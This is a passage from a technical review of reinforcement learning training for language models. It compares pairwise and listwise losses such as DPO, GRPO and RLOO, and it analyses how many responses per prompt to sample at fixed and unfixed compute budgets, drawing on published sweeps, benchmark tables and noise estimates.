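| MPO | 51.2 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 44.9 | 42.7 | 4.5 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 11.3 |
| Softmax | 50.9 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 46.1 | 8.8 |

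Without the likelihood term, all four group losses collapsed by the end of training, while the random pair lost only 3 points. Even at their best checkpoints, the group losses did no better than the pair, except for softmax, which led by 0.3. The advantage of groups in this study therefore depends on the likelihood term, which does not compare responses. Leng and colleagues found that the good responses became much less likely without this term, the same failure that Cho and colleagues described for pairs. Losses that push down eight responses per prompt may well be more prone to this failure than a loss that pushes down one. A larger β might also have prevented the collapse, but all these runs used β = 2.

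The term could favour groups in another way, since a group run trains the model to imitate eight good responses per prompt and a pair run only one. But imitation alone gave only a small gain: fine-tuning on only the good responses raised the score from 39.0 to 42.7.

Every group loss beat random pairs at the same β. But changing β moved the all-pairs score by up to 6.4 points, while the largest lead of all pairs over random pairs at the same β was 4.2 points, and all pairs at β = 15 did worse than random pairs at β = 2. The comparison with random pairs on this model was fair because they were tuned over the same four values of β as the group losses, but best-versus-worst pairs were tested only at β = 2. The 32B runs also used only β = 2, which probably hurt the margin loss's results.

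### The same responses with a different loss

Leng and colleagues also ran an online test in which Qwen3-4B-Base sampled eight responses to each mathematics prompt and a program checked the answers. With the likelihood term, training on one pair per prompt gave an average of 45.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, and the group losses gave 46.6 to 47.6. Sampling was the same for every method, but the pair run used only two of the eight responses in the gradient pass. Adding the likelihood term raised the pair run's average by 2.2 points, slightly more than the 1.9 points gained by then switching to the best group loss.

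GRPO already uses all N responses, so replacing its loss with a listwise one changes the form of the loss without changing how many responses it uses. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, made this comparison. Let v_i be the change in response i's average log-probability per token since the policy sampled it. Their method turns the rewards and these changes into two sets of shares,

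$$q_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}},$$

and reduces the KL divergence between them. This is close to the KL loss of Sun and colleagues, with the policy that generated the samples in place of a fixed reference. The forward version minimises Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i), and the reverse version swaps p and q. With two responses, one right and one wrong, and τ equal to the group's standard deviation of 1/2, the forward version resembles DPO except that its target share for the right answer is 88% instead of 100%.

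Qu and colleagues prove that if τ is the group's standard deviation, the reverse version's first update after sampling is the same as that of GRPO without clipping or a drift penalty. The two differ only in later updates on the same batch, and the main runs used two updates per batch.

The experiments compared both versions with three methods that scale the advantages differently: GRPO; Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation; and MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward. Each comparison used N = 8, the same prompts and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with τ set to match the method's scaling. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

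| Policy | Scaling | Original method | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 32.5 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dr. GRPO | 32.2 | 33.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MaxRL | 32.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 47.6 | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dr. GRPO | 49.1 | 49.5 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | MaxRL | 48.6 | 50.5 | 50.6 |

The forward version gained 1.9 points on average and the reverse version gained 1.0. All methods used the same number of samples and the same number of responses in the gradient pass, which makes this the cleanest test of loss form among these studies. They also used the same tuning settings, but the losses produce gradients of different sizes, so one learning rate may not suit them all equally.

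In a separate test with one update per batch, the reverse version's training curve was nearly identical to GRPO's, as the theory predicts. Any real gain the reverse version shows in the table must therefore come from the second update on each batch. In the same test, the forward version still learned faster at first and was more likely to find at least one correct answer in many attempts.

Qu and colleagues credit the forward divergence with preserving a wider range of answers. It also changes how much each prompt counts, even at the first update. The total upward push on the correct responses in a group of eight is:

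| Correct responses | GRPO | Forward version, same τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

GRPO gives a hard prompt and a correspondingly easy one the same weight, while the forward version gives the hard one about five times as much. Matching τ does not remove this difference, so some of the gain over GRPO may come from the emphasis on hard prompts. That emphasis can't explain the whole gain, because MaxRL has a similar emphasis and the forward version still beat it by about 2 points.

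Comparing responses within the group seems essential. When Qu and colleagues kept the target shares q_i but trained on each response separately, with the loss −Σ q_i log π(y_i|x), performance fell far below GRPO's. That loss raises the probability of every sampled response, including the wrong ones, and has no baseline to offset this. They also varied the group size N from 2 to 32 on Countdown, a number puzzle, and both listwise versions had their largest advantage over GRPO when groups were small.

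## Published training recipes and group-size sweeps without a fixed budget

Both online comparisons of losses used N = 8, a very common setting. A setting can become common because it works well, because it is a library's default, or because many teams copied the same earlier paper, so published recipes are weak evidence about the best N. A sweep over N is better evidence, but in the sweeps below, runs with larger groups also used more samples in total.

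### What developers chose

*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports training an openly released model for mathematics and search tasks with GRPO at two scales, one with 24 problems per step and 16 responses per problem, the other with 384 problems per step and 8 responses per problem. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* reports training the GroundNext models, also openly released, with RLOO, using 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt.

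Research papers use similar values. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, used N = 8 to train models to reason about images. The value is also 8 in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) and in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models on mathematics. It is 16 in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of models that classify unsafe text, and 5 in *Search-E1*.

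| Source | Task | N | Prompts per step | Responses per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZGCM-1*, smaller scale | Mathematics and search | 16 | 24 | 384 |
| *ZGCM-1*, larger scale | Mathematics and search | 8 | 384 | 3,072 |
| *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* | Locating items on a screen | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| Huang and colleagues | Reasoning about images | 8 | 384 | 3,072 |
| *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* | Mathematics | 8 | 256 (128 for one model) | 2,048 (1,024) |
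| *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* | Calling software tools | 8 | 256 | 2,048 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Safety classification | 16 | 128 | 2,048 |
| *Search-E1* | Answering questions with a search engine | 5 | 256 | 1,280 |

All of these recipes use GRPO, RLOO or a close variant, so none needs a pairing rule. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses 64 responses per question, at least four times as many as in any row of the table.

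The number of prompts per step varies 16-fold across the recipes, while N varies only about threefold. At its larger scale, *ZGCM-1* samples eight times as many responses per step, entirely by adding problems. This is consistent with the theory, although the description of the settings does not compare the two scales. Gong and colleagues also estimate that the gradient error at N = 8 to 16 is close to its minimum on real mathematics problems, so the usual choices are probably sensible there, though many others would be too.

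The choices of 8 are not independent, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks from the number of rows. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* takes its shared GRPO settings from earlier work. The GroundNext and *Search-E1* teams also followed other papers, though both support their choice with a sweep, as do Huang and colleagues. The other four sources list N among their hyperparameters.

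The numbers of prompts and responses per step are also less comparable than they look, because some papers split each batch into several updates. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* and *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* split each batch of 256 prompts into four updates of 64, and Huang and colleagues split their batches into three updates of 128. The theoretical trade-off between prompts and responses applies to each update, so the relevant number of prompts in these papers is 64 or 128.

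Some of the recipes also generate more responses than they train on. *ZGCM-1* and Huang and colleagues replace silent groups with fresh ones. The program in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* draws 384 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 256, so it samples at least 3,072 responses to train on 2,048. The compute needed per response also varies widely, since the length limit is 512 tokens in *Paved with True Intents* and 65,536 in *ZGCM-1*.

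### An early comparison of two and four responses

In an early sweep without a fixed budget, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) doubled the number of samples in their RLOO experiments, which raised the average win rate by only 0.6 points.

RAFT gained more in the same experiments, with its average win rate rising 3.4 points, from 56.1% at N = 2 to 59.5% at N = 4. That makes sense, because a larger N improves the single response that RAFT imitates, whereas in RLOO it only reduces noise. RLOO with two responses (61.3%) still beat RAFT with four, so using every sample helped more than doubling their number.

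### Three sweeps and their defaults

In the more recent sweeps, scores rise a little or not at all up to the value each team adopted, and hardly change beyond it.

| Study | Below the default | Default | Above the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 56.5 (N = 5) | 57.5 (N = 8) | 57.4 (N = 12), 57.7 (N = 16) |
| *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* | 63.4 (N = 4) | 63.3 (N = 8) | 63.5 (N = 32) |
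| *Search-E1* | 43.1 (N = 3) | 44.0 (N = 5) | 44.1 (N = 8) |

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for two passes over about 39,000 problems and measured its average score on eight benchmarks. Their method, VPPO, is a variant of DAPO that concentrates the update on tokens that depend on the image. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 8 raised the score by 1.0 point. Compared with 8 responses, 12 scored 0.1 points lower and 16 scored 0.2 points higher with twice the sampling, so they kept 8 as the best balance of quality and compute.

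The average doesn't show how much the benchmarks differed. The MMK12 score rose with each increase in N, from 80.7 at N = 5 to 84.2 at N = 16, while the MMMU-Pro score began at 36.8 and ended at 37.0. The steady rise on MMK12 may be real, but if the scores were pure noise, at least one of eight independent benchmarks would still rise with every increase in N about 29% of the time.

The computer-use sweep is the flattest of the three, with 0.2 points between the highest and lowest scores despite an eightfold range in N. Among its four benchmarks, ScreenSpot-Pro rose by 1.4 points from N = 4 to N = 32, while OSWorld-G fell by 1.1.

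A better choice of N had little room to improve results here, because reinforcement learning added only 2.0 points to the final 3-billion-parameter model, which supervised fine-tuning had already made strong. The sweep also used a preliminary version of that model, about 5,100 examples and GRPO, whereas the final models used 10,000 examples and RLOO. RLOO did slightly better than GRPO in a separate test, but the GRPO scores in that test are identical to those of the sweep's N = 32 run. Neither the sweep nor the separate test seems to have covered RLOO with N = 8, the combination used in the final recipe.

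*Search-E1* alternates GRPO with a stage that trains the model to search as it would if it could see the queries from one of its own successful attempts. Reducing the group size N from 5 to 3 lowered the score by 0.9 points and cut running time by 28%. Increasing N from 5 to 8 added 0.1 points and took 46% longer. Running time rose by less than the 60% increase in group size, at least partly because the run also includes a separate sampling stage that makes five attempts per question regardless of N.

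In a smaller sweep that goes down to N = 2, Lian (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Countdown number puzzle (*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*). The accuracy curves show a clear gain from N = 2 to N = 4 and a marginal one from N = 4 to N = 8.

Lian also found that smaller groups let the policy drift further from the reference model, and that DAPO with N = 2 did poorly without a drift penalty. A stronger penalty may therefore provide some of the stability of a larger group without extra samples. In the GRPO runs, however, penalty coefficients of 0.0075 and 0.01 worked best, while 0.04 made the model much worse.

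### What the extra samples could have done elsewhere

With the prompts and the number of steps fixed, extra responses appear to add little beyond 5 to 8 per prompt. But these sweeps cannot show whether going from 5 to 8 was a good use of the samples. With N = 5, Huang and colleagues could have used the same total number of samples to run 60% more steps, or to train on 614 prompts per step instead of 384. They tested neither option, and either might have added more or less than a point.

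The sweeps are more informative when they find no gain from a larger N, because the larger-N run gets extra samples without reducing the number of prompts or training steps. At an equal budget, it would have to reduce one of them, which would rarely help. If 32 responses per prompt cannot beat 4 with eight times the sampling, they are unlikely to win with the same sampling, unless the larger groups needed a higher learning rate to show their advantage.

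*Search-E1* gives enough detail to estimate what a fairer comparison might have looked like. It attributes the weaker result at N = 3 to small groups often having all right or all wrong answers, which provide no training signal. After the first round of training, 44% of questions had both right and wrong answers among five attempts. If three of the five were kept at random, they would still include both kinds 60% of the time when one attempt differed from the other four, and 90% of the time when the split was three to two. So between 26% and 40% of groups of three would be mixed.

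With 256 questions per step, that gives 113 mixed groups at N = 5 and between 68 and 101 at N = 3, so the explanation holds for the sweep as the team ran it. But each step at N = 5 used 1,280 responses. At N = 3, the same number of responses would cover 427 questions and give between 113 and 169 mixed groups. With equal sampling, silent groups would not have put N = 3 at a disadvantage, although each small group would still have had a noisier baseline.

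In the same study, a control run with GRPO alone, at N = 5, scored 41.5 after 200 steps and 42.6 after 400. It peaked at 42.7 after 500 steps and fell back to 42.2 by step 700. Doubling the samples by training for 400 steps instead of 200 added 1.1 points, but training beyond that brought no lasting gain. Once a run has levelled off like this, using samples for extra steps instead of larger groups would probably gain nothing, and new questions or a different training stage may be a better use of the computation.

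### How the differences compare with noise

*Search-E1* repeated its full training schedule with three random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.6 points in the average score, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The loss of 0.9 points at N = 3 is only slightly larger than that, and the gain of 0.1 points at N = 8 is far too small to interpret.

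The other sweeps give one score per setting with no spread between training runs, so their noise has to be guessed. If the standard deviation is between 0.6 points and the 1.5 reported in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the 1.0-point gain that Huang and colleagues found between N = 5 and N = 8 is 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations of the difference between two runs. A single pair of runs could easily produce a gain of that size by chance, though they call it substantial. The differences in the computer-use sweep, at most 0.2 points, are well within the noise at either end of that range.

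Several sweeps on different tasks look flat above a group size of 8. They probably would not all look flat if larger groups regularly added three or four points, but a gain of one point could have gone unnoticed.

Theory also suggests that going beyond 8 responses could still help. With the number of prompts fixed, the sampling noise in the gradient falls roughly in proportion to 1/(N − 1), so going from 8 responses to 16 removes about 70% as much noise as going from 5 to 8. If scores improved in proportion to the noise removed, the 1.0 point gained between 5 and 8 would imply another 0.7 points between 8 and 16. Huang and colleagues observed 0.2, but the shortfall of 0.5 is again smaller than the likely difference between two runs, so their sweep cannot show whether returns stop at 8 or only shrink.

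Other settings had much clearer effects. Huang and colleagues varied the coefficient of an entropy penalty, which limits how random the policy becomes, in their DAPO baseline. The average score was 49.0 without the penalty, 52.7 at 0.02 and 55.0 at 0.06. A team with a few runs to spare would probably learn more by tuning a setting like this than by comparing N = 8 with N = 12.

None of these sweeps repeated training enough to measure the effect of N properly. For a true difference of one point to equal two standard errors, a team would need three training runs per setting if the standard deviation between runs is 0.6 points, and 18 if it is 1.5. Detecting a 0.2-point gain by the same standard would take 72 runs per setting even with the smaller standard deviation.

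## Group-size sweeps at a fixed sampling budget

At a fixed total of sampled responses, a larger N means fewer steps or fewer prompts per step. The sweeps below handle this tradeoff differently. In some, the best N grows with the budget, although gradient-noise theory implies that it should stay the same.

### Two plots of the same runs

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* trained base and instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with N from 4 to 32. N = 32 did best when runs used the same number of distinct prompts, but at equal computation the best N rose with the compute budget.

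After 10,000 prompts, the run with N = 32 has sampled 320,000 responses and the run with N = 4 has sampled 40,000. Plotting against computation instead of prompts therefore shifts the N = 32 curve right by a factor of about eight relative to the N = 4 curve.

The study's scaling law roughly indicates how much that shift matters. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, the fitted error is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.047, so eight times the computation lowers it by about 9%. After the same number of prompts, the error with N = 32 would therefore need to be at least 9% lower than with N = 4, or the smaller group could do as well by training for longer.

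*Scaling Behaviors* argues that larger groups give steadier updates but use more computation, so they are worthwhile only when it is plentiful. The study tested only four values of N, up to 32, so it could not show whether the best N eventually stops rising as computation increases.

### The IsoCompute sweep

Cheng and colleagues tested a much wider range. They used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours and trained three models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO. To sort mathematics problems by difficulty, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempt each one 16 times. The easy set has 6,000 problems that it solved 30% to 60% of the time, and the hard set has 5,000 that it solved at most once. Each set has another 300 problems for validation.

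N ranged from 8 to 2,048 and B from 32 to 1,024, in powers of two. To fit the hardware, the team capped the responses per step at 65,536 on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set. These caps limited N to 2,048 on the easy set and 512 on the hard set, and N could reach those values only at B = 32, the smallest number of prompts.

Batches that differ this much in size need different learning rates. A search at 1,024 responses per step gave a rate of 10⁻⁶. The team then tried three rules at 8,192 responses: keep the rate constant, raise it in proportion to the batch, or raise it in proportion to the square root of the batch. The constant rate learned more slowly and the proportional one was unstable, so they chose the square root:

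$$\text{learning rate}=10^{-6}\sqrt{\frac{B\times N}{1024}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the sampling noise in the gradient, and the rule then doubles the learning rate. This gives a rate of 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the smallest batch in the sweep (32 × 8) and 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. The three rules were tested only on the easy set and only up to an eighth of the largest batch, so applying this rule to the biggest runs is an extrapolation.

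The two sets also needed different regularisation. On the easy set, the policy's answers became too uniform unless the loss included an entropy bonus, which Cheng and colleagues paired with a penalty for drift. On the hard set, both terms made training unstable, so they removed both. They report that the trends on the easy set were the same without these terms.

### How the best N changes with the budget

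At each validation check, the team recorded the number of responses sampled so far and the average success rate over four answers per problem. They sorted success rates into narrow bins, half a percentage point wide in one example, and kept a checkpoint only if it reached a higher bin than any earlier one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve through the remaining points for each N. The upper edge of these curves is the *frontier*, and the best N for a given budget is the one whose curve is highest at that budget.

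With B = 32 on the easy set, small groups improved quickly and then flattened out, and larger groups overtook them one after another. The best N rose with the budget to 512 and stayed there, although the sweep went up to 2,048. On the hard set, the best N also rose but levelled off at a lower value, and N = 512 finished below some smaller groups.

The same pattern held at other values of B, though with B = 1,024 the best N seemed to level off at only 16. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the cap on responses per step caused this, and on the hard set 16 was the largest group size the cap allowed at that B.

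Large groups also performed best at high budgets for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the best N differed between models. On their easy sets, N = 128 stopped improving validation scores or lowered them while training rewards kept rising. With PPO, which uses a critic instead of the group mean as a baseline, larger groups were clearly better on the hard set, but the larger values of N were hard to tell apart on the easy set.

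### Difficulty, the target and the size of the prompt set

Harder problems favour smaller groups, even though a large group is more likely to contain a rare correct answer. Cheng and colleagues argue that on the hard set a large N uses many samples on problems that the policy still fails to solve, while a small N allows more updates on problems where it has begun to succeed. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since at a fixed number of samples, small groups produce more silent groups but also more groups with both right and wrong answers.

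The best N also depends on whether the team measures *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct answer out of four, or *reliability*, the share with all four correct. The best N was larger for reliability on the easy set and larger for coverage on the hard set. On the easy set, the policy could already find a correct answer to most problems, so the remaining gain came from making correct answers consistent.

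The contrast was sharpest on problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. Larger groups improved coverage there, but reliability was highest at N = 64, and N = 256 could do worse. On such problems, a larger N therefore makes more sense for a team that samples and checks many answers than for one that uses the first answer.

Smaller prompt sets lowered the best N. It reached 512 with 6,000 easy problems but only 256 with 500, where N = 512 made validation scores worse. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting from repeated passes over the prompts. The number of passes can't be the whole explanation, because at equal C a run with N = 512 makes half as many passes as one with N = 256. The square-root rule also sets the learning rate about 1.4 times as high for the larger group, which may cause overfitting in fewer passes.

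### What selecting the best checkpoints does to the fit

Cheng and colleagues define the frontier at budget C as the highest validation reward that any run has reached within that budget. Discarding checkpoints that set no record leaves this maximum unchanged, and they report that including those checkpoints made the fit noisier without changing the curve.

The maximum of many noisy measurements tends to exceed the true best performance. With four answers to each of 300 problems, sampling noise alone can give a success rate a standard deviation of up to 1.4 points, nearly three times the width of a half-point bin, so some of the record scores must be high by chance. The paper reports no repeated training runs for the sweep, so the noise between runs is unknown.

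Chance probably did not create the upward trend. If the checks came at regular step intervals, small groups got more of them for the same number of responses, and so had more chances to record a high score by luck. Noise matters more where the curves for neighbouring values of N nearly coincide, because a one-point difference there could decide whether the best N is 128 or 512.

Some of the rise in the best N is also unavoidable. A budget of 65,536 responses allows 256 steps with 32 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, but only one step with 2,048 responses per prompt, so the largest group cannot be the best at that budget. The fitted curve for the best N can rise and level off but cannot fall. It is more informative that small groups stopped improving at high budgets while larger ones continued to improve. This happened on several models and problem sets, so the direction of the trend is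 fairly secure, but I would treat the exact values of N as rough.

To check the frontier, the team could choose the best N at each budget from the first set of runs, then compare its scores with those of neighbouring values in a second set.

### Interference between problems

For a single training problem and a simple policy that stores a separate number for each possible answer, theory favours small groups. Cheng and colleagues adapt an existing result to show that the gap to the best policy after t steps is at most of the order of

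$$\frac{a}{Nt}+\frac{b}{t},$$

where a depends on the sampling noise and b does not. At a fixed total of Nt responses, the first term is constant and the second shrinks with more steps. The best choice would be the smallest N and as many steps as possible, the opposite of what the sweep found at high budgets.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to *interference*, in which an update that helps with one problem can make the policy worse at another. Even on the easy set, where the starting model had some success on every problem, a noticeable share of training problems ended with a success rate close to zero. Final success rates were more even across problems with N = 128 than with N = 8 at the same sampling budget. On the hard set, training with the small group size brought success rates on some problems close to perfect but left many problems unsolved, while the large group size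 left fewer at zero.

The model lost the ability to solve some problems, which is decent evidence of interference, but the evidence linking this to group size is weaker. Cheng and colleagues compared N = 8 after 16 passes over the easy problems with N = 128 after one pass. With the same B, the smaller group took 16 times as many steps at a quarter of the learning rate, so the sum of its learning rates was four times as large. Training with right-or-wrong rewards tends to push success rates toward zero or one, and the N = 8 policy may simply have been further along in that process. Comparing the two policies at the same average success rate would be fairer.

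A separate experiment tested whether large groups help by giving a better baseline. All three settings used 128 prompts per step:

1. 256 responses per prompt, all used in the update.
2. 64 responses per prompt, all used in the update.
3. 256 responses per prompt to calculate the advantages, with a random 64 of them used in the update.

The first setting did best and the other two were about equal, so the better baseline added almost nothing. This is consistent with the theory, because estimating the baseline at N = 64 raises the sampling noise by less than 2%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that large groups help mainly through wider exploration. But the first setting also averaged its gradient over four times as many responses as the others, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this averaging from that of exploration.

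### Sweeps with a constant batch

In the results so far, B stayed fixed and a larger N meant fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues also ran sweeps that fixed the number of responses per step, so a larger N meant fewer prompts per step. With 8,192 responses per step on the easy set, runs with few steps did best with many prompts and small groups. As the number of steps grew, the best N rose and the best B fell. On the hard set, the best N showed no steady trend.

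When the team varied N, B and M together, the best N still rose with the budget. B had little effect on the easy set, where validation reward varied by 1.9% across values of B at N = 16 and by 9.2% across values of N at B = 32. On the hard set, the ranges were 2.2% and 3.1%, respectively. The team advises choosing N according to the total budget, using the smallest B that keeps training stable, and putting the rest of the budget into steps.

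Khatri and colleagues found no such trend at 768 responses per step. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, and this test applied the training recipe they propose, ScaleRL, to an 8-billion-parameter model and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The four group sizes, from 8 to 32, led to nearly the same predicted final pass rate. The fitted curves also contain information about speed:

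| N | Prompts per step | Predicted final pass rate | Share of the run's total gain by 4,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 0.585 | 75% |
| 16 | 48 | 0.610 | 70% |
| 24 | 32 | 0.590 | 65% |
| 32 | 24 | 0.595 | 65% |

The last column comes from putting the published parameters into the fitted formula. Smaller groups approached their final level slightly sooner, as in the IsoCompute sweep, but the parameters that set the speed have no clear error margin. Khatri and colleagues say the choice of N has a second-order effect at this batch size and suggest that differences may become clearer with 2,000 or more responses per step.

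Zhou and colleagues ran their sweeps to test the prediction that the best N does not depend on the budget. In the first sweep, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K's school mathematics problems with 1,024 responses per step and N from 4 to 128. They repeated each setting five times, which is unusual in this literature, and measured accuracy after 200, 300, 400, 600 and 800 steps. N = 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, though N = 16 came very close twice, and most differences were not statistically significant.

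The five checkpoints come from the same runs, so they are not independent evidence, and a value of N that gets lucky seeds can stay ahead at all five. The number of passes over the training data also varied widely, since GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems and 800 steps amount to roughly 27 passes with N = 4, three with N = 32 and less than one with N = 128. The result still fits the formula reasonably well. The constants that Gong and colleagues measured on GSM8K give a best N of 18, and the gradient error at N = 32 would be only about 2% higher.

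The second sweep trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and varied the number of responses per step, with one run per setting. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Responses per step | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
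| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 |

The best N is 64 at the first two budgets and 128 at the third, but it leads by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, far less than the run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.5 points in *Scaling Behaviors*. Averaged over the three budgets, N = 64 scores 77.8% and the others score between 76.3% and 77.2%, differences that could easily arise by chance. Quadrupling the responses per step raised the average accuracy across all group sizes by only 0.2 points. Because extra samples helped so little, the sweep was unlikely to show how best to divide them. It doesn't confirm that the best N is constant, and the shift to 128 is little evidence that it changes.

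### Does the best N grow with the budget?

The studies differ in what they gave up for a larger N:

| Experiment | N | A larger N meant fewer | Best N |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Behaviors* | 4–32 | Steps | Rose with computation |
| Cheng and colleagues, B = 32 | 8–2,048 | Steps | Rose, then levelled off |
| Cheng and colleagues, fixed batch, easy | Up to several hundred | Prompts per step | Rose with the number of steps |
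| Cheng and colleagues, fixed batch, hard | Up to several hundred | Prompts per step | No steady trend |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8–32 | Prompts per step | No clear difference |
| Zhou and colleagues, GSM8K | 4–128 | Prompts per step | Usually 32 |
| Zhou and colleagues, MATH | 4–128 | Prompts per step | 64, 64, 128 |

In the first two rows, B is fixed, so raising N also makes the whole batch larger. The formula for the best N answers a different question, namely how to divide a batch of a given size between prompts and responses. The theory of Zhou and colleagues can in fact produce a rising N when B is fixed. With a constant learning rate, they bound the expected gap to the best policy by an expression of the form

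$$q^{M}\Delta_0+K\,E,$$

where Δ₀ is the gap at the start, q is slightly less than 1, E is the largest squared gradient error and K is a constant that grows with the learning rate. The first term shrinks with every step. The second is a floor set by noise, which more steps cannot lower. A short run should therefore use small groups and take many steps. Once a run is long enough to reach its floor, a larger group helps by lowering it.

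The next table gives an example with B = 32. It uses the constants that Gong and colleagues measured on competition problems, where c₂ and c₃ are each about 507 times c₁, and scales the learning rate by the square-root rule. The starting gap of 1, the floor of 0.2 at N = 8 and the step sizes are invented. Each step removes 1% of the remaining gap at N = 8, 2% at N = 32 and so on.

| Total responses | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 | N = 512 | N = 2,048 |
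|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.81 | – |
| 204,800 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 819,200 | 0.20 | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.17 |
| 3.3 million | 0.20 | 0.095 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| 13 million | 0.20 | 0.095 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.054 |

The best N rises from 8 to 512 and then stays there, much as in the IsoCompute sweep. It levels off because extra responses cannot reduce the error from having only 32 prompts, while the learning rate keeps rising with N. Under the square-root rule, the floor is lowest when N is close to c₂/c₁, whatever the invented values are. The ratio here is 507, and its closeness to the 512 at which the IsoCompute sweep levelled off is probably partly luck, since the models and problems were different. But the example shows that the best N can rise at fixed B without interference and without contradicting the formula.

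The formula conflicts with the advice to keep B small. With the same constants, a batch of about 16,400 responses would have nearly half the gradient error with 683 prompts and 24 responses per prompt that it would have with 32 prompts and 512 responses per prompt. So a team with a larger budget should increase the batch by adding prompts. Khatri and colleagues have some evidence for this. Raising the batch from 768 to 2,048 responses, with 16 per prompt, slowed learning at first but raised the predicted final pass rate from 0.610 to 0.645, a gain larger than their error margin of 0.02.

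On Cheng and colleagues' easy set, however, the best N rose even when B could vary, and adding prompts hardly helped. Gradient noise does not explain this, because extra prompts reduce noise at least as well as extra responses do. The problems' narrow range of difficulty may make their gradients unusually similar. That would lower c₁ and raise the best N, but it would also make prompts and responses nearly interchangeable, so it would not explain why N mattered so much more than B.

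One possible cause is repetition of prompts. At equal C, how often each prompt is visited depends on N but not on B. With 8,192 responses per step, a run with N = 8 makes about 17 passes over the 6,000 easy problems in 100 steps, while a run with N = 512 covers about a quarter of them once. Cheng and colleagues say that large B overfits on the easy set through repeated passes. Their result with 500 problems complicates this account, because very large groups were less useful on the smaller set, where prompts repeat more often.

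GRPO's objective also changes with N but not with B, because dividing by each group's standard deviation gives more weight to prompts with very high or very low success rates as groups grow. This could explain why large groups helped most with reliability on easy problems and coverage on hard ones. Under PPO, the weak effect of N on the easy set fits this explanation, but its clear effect on the hard set does not. Khatri and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which largely removes this influence of N, and they used far more problems, so their flat result is consistent with both explanations. The noise formula also predicts a flat result, since the gradient error differs by only about 6% between N = 8 and N = 32 with the constants used above.

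A sweep with RLOO on prompts that never repeat would remove both effects. If the best N still rose with the number of steps at a constant batch size, the noise formula would be missing an important factor, perhaps interference. If the best N stayed around 20 or 30, teams with enough prompts could keep N constant and use larger budgets for more prompts and steps.

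## Experiments with two responses and with hundreds

Wu and colleagues recommend training GRPO with two responses per prompt, while Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, recommend hundreds and use 512. Both compare their choice with 16 responses per prompt.

### GRPO as a contrast between right and wrong

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO contrasts a group's right responses with its wrong ones, much as DPO contrasts a chosen response with a rejected one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two methods do essentially the same thing, and that a larger group only supplies more examples for each side of the contrast. At N = 2, a group with one right and one wrong answer is a DPO pair made from fresh samples. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) independently derives the same contrast. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that the GRPO and DPO gradients are sums of the same right-minus-wrong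 differences and differ only in their positive weights.

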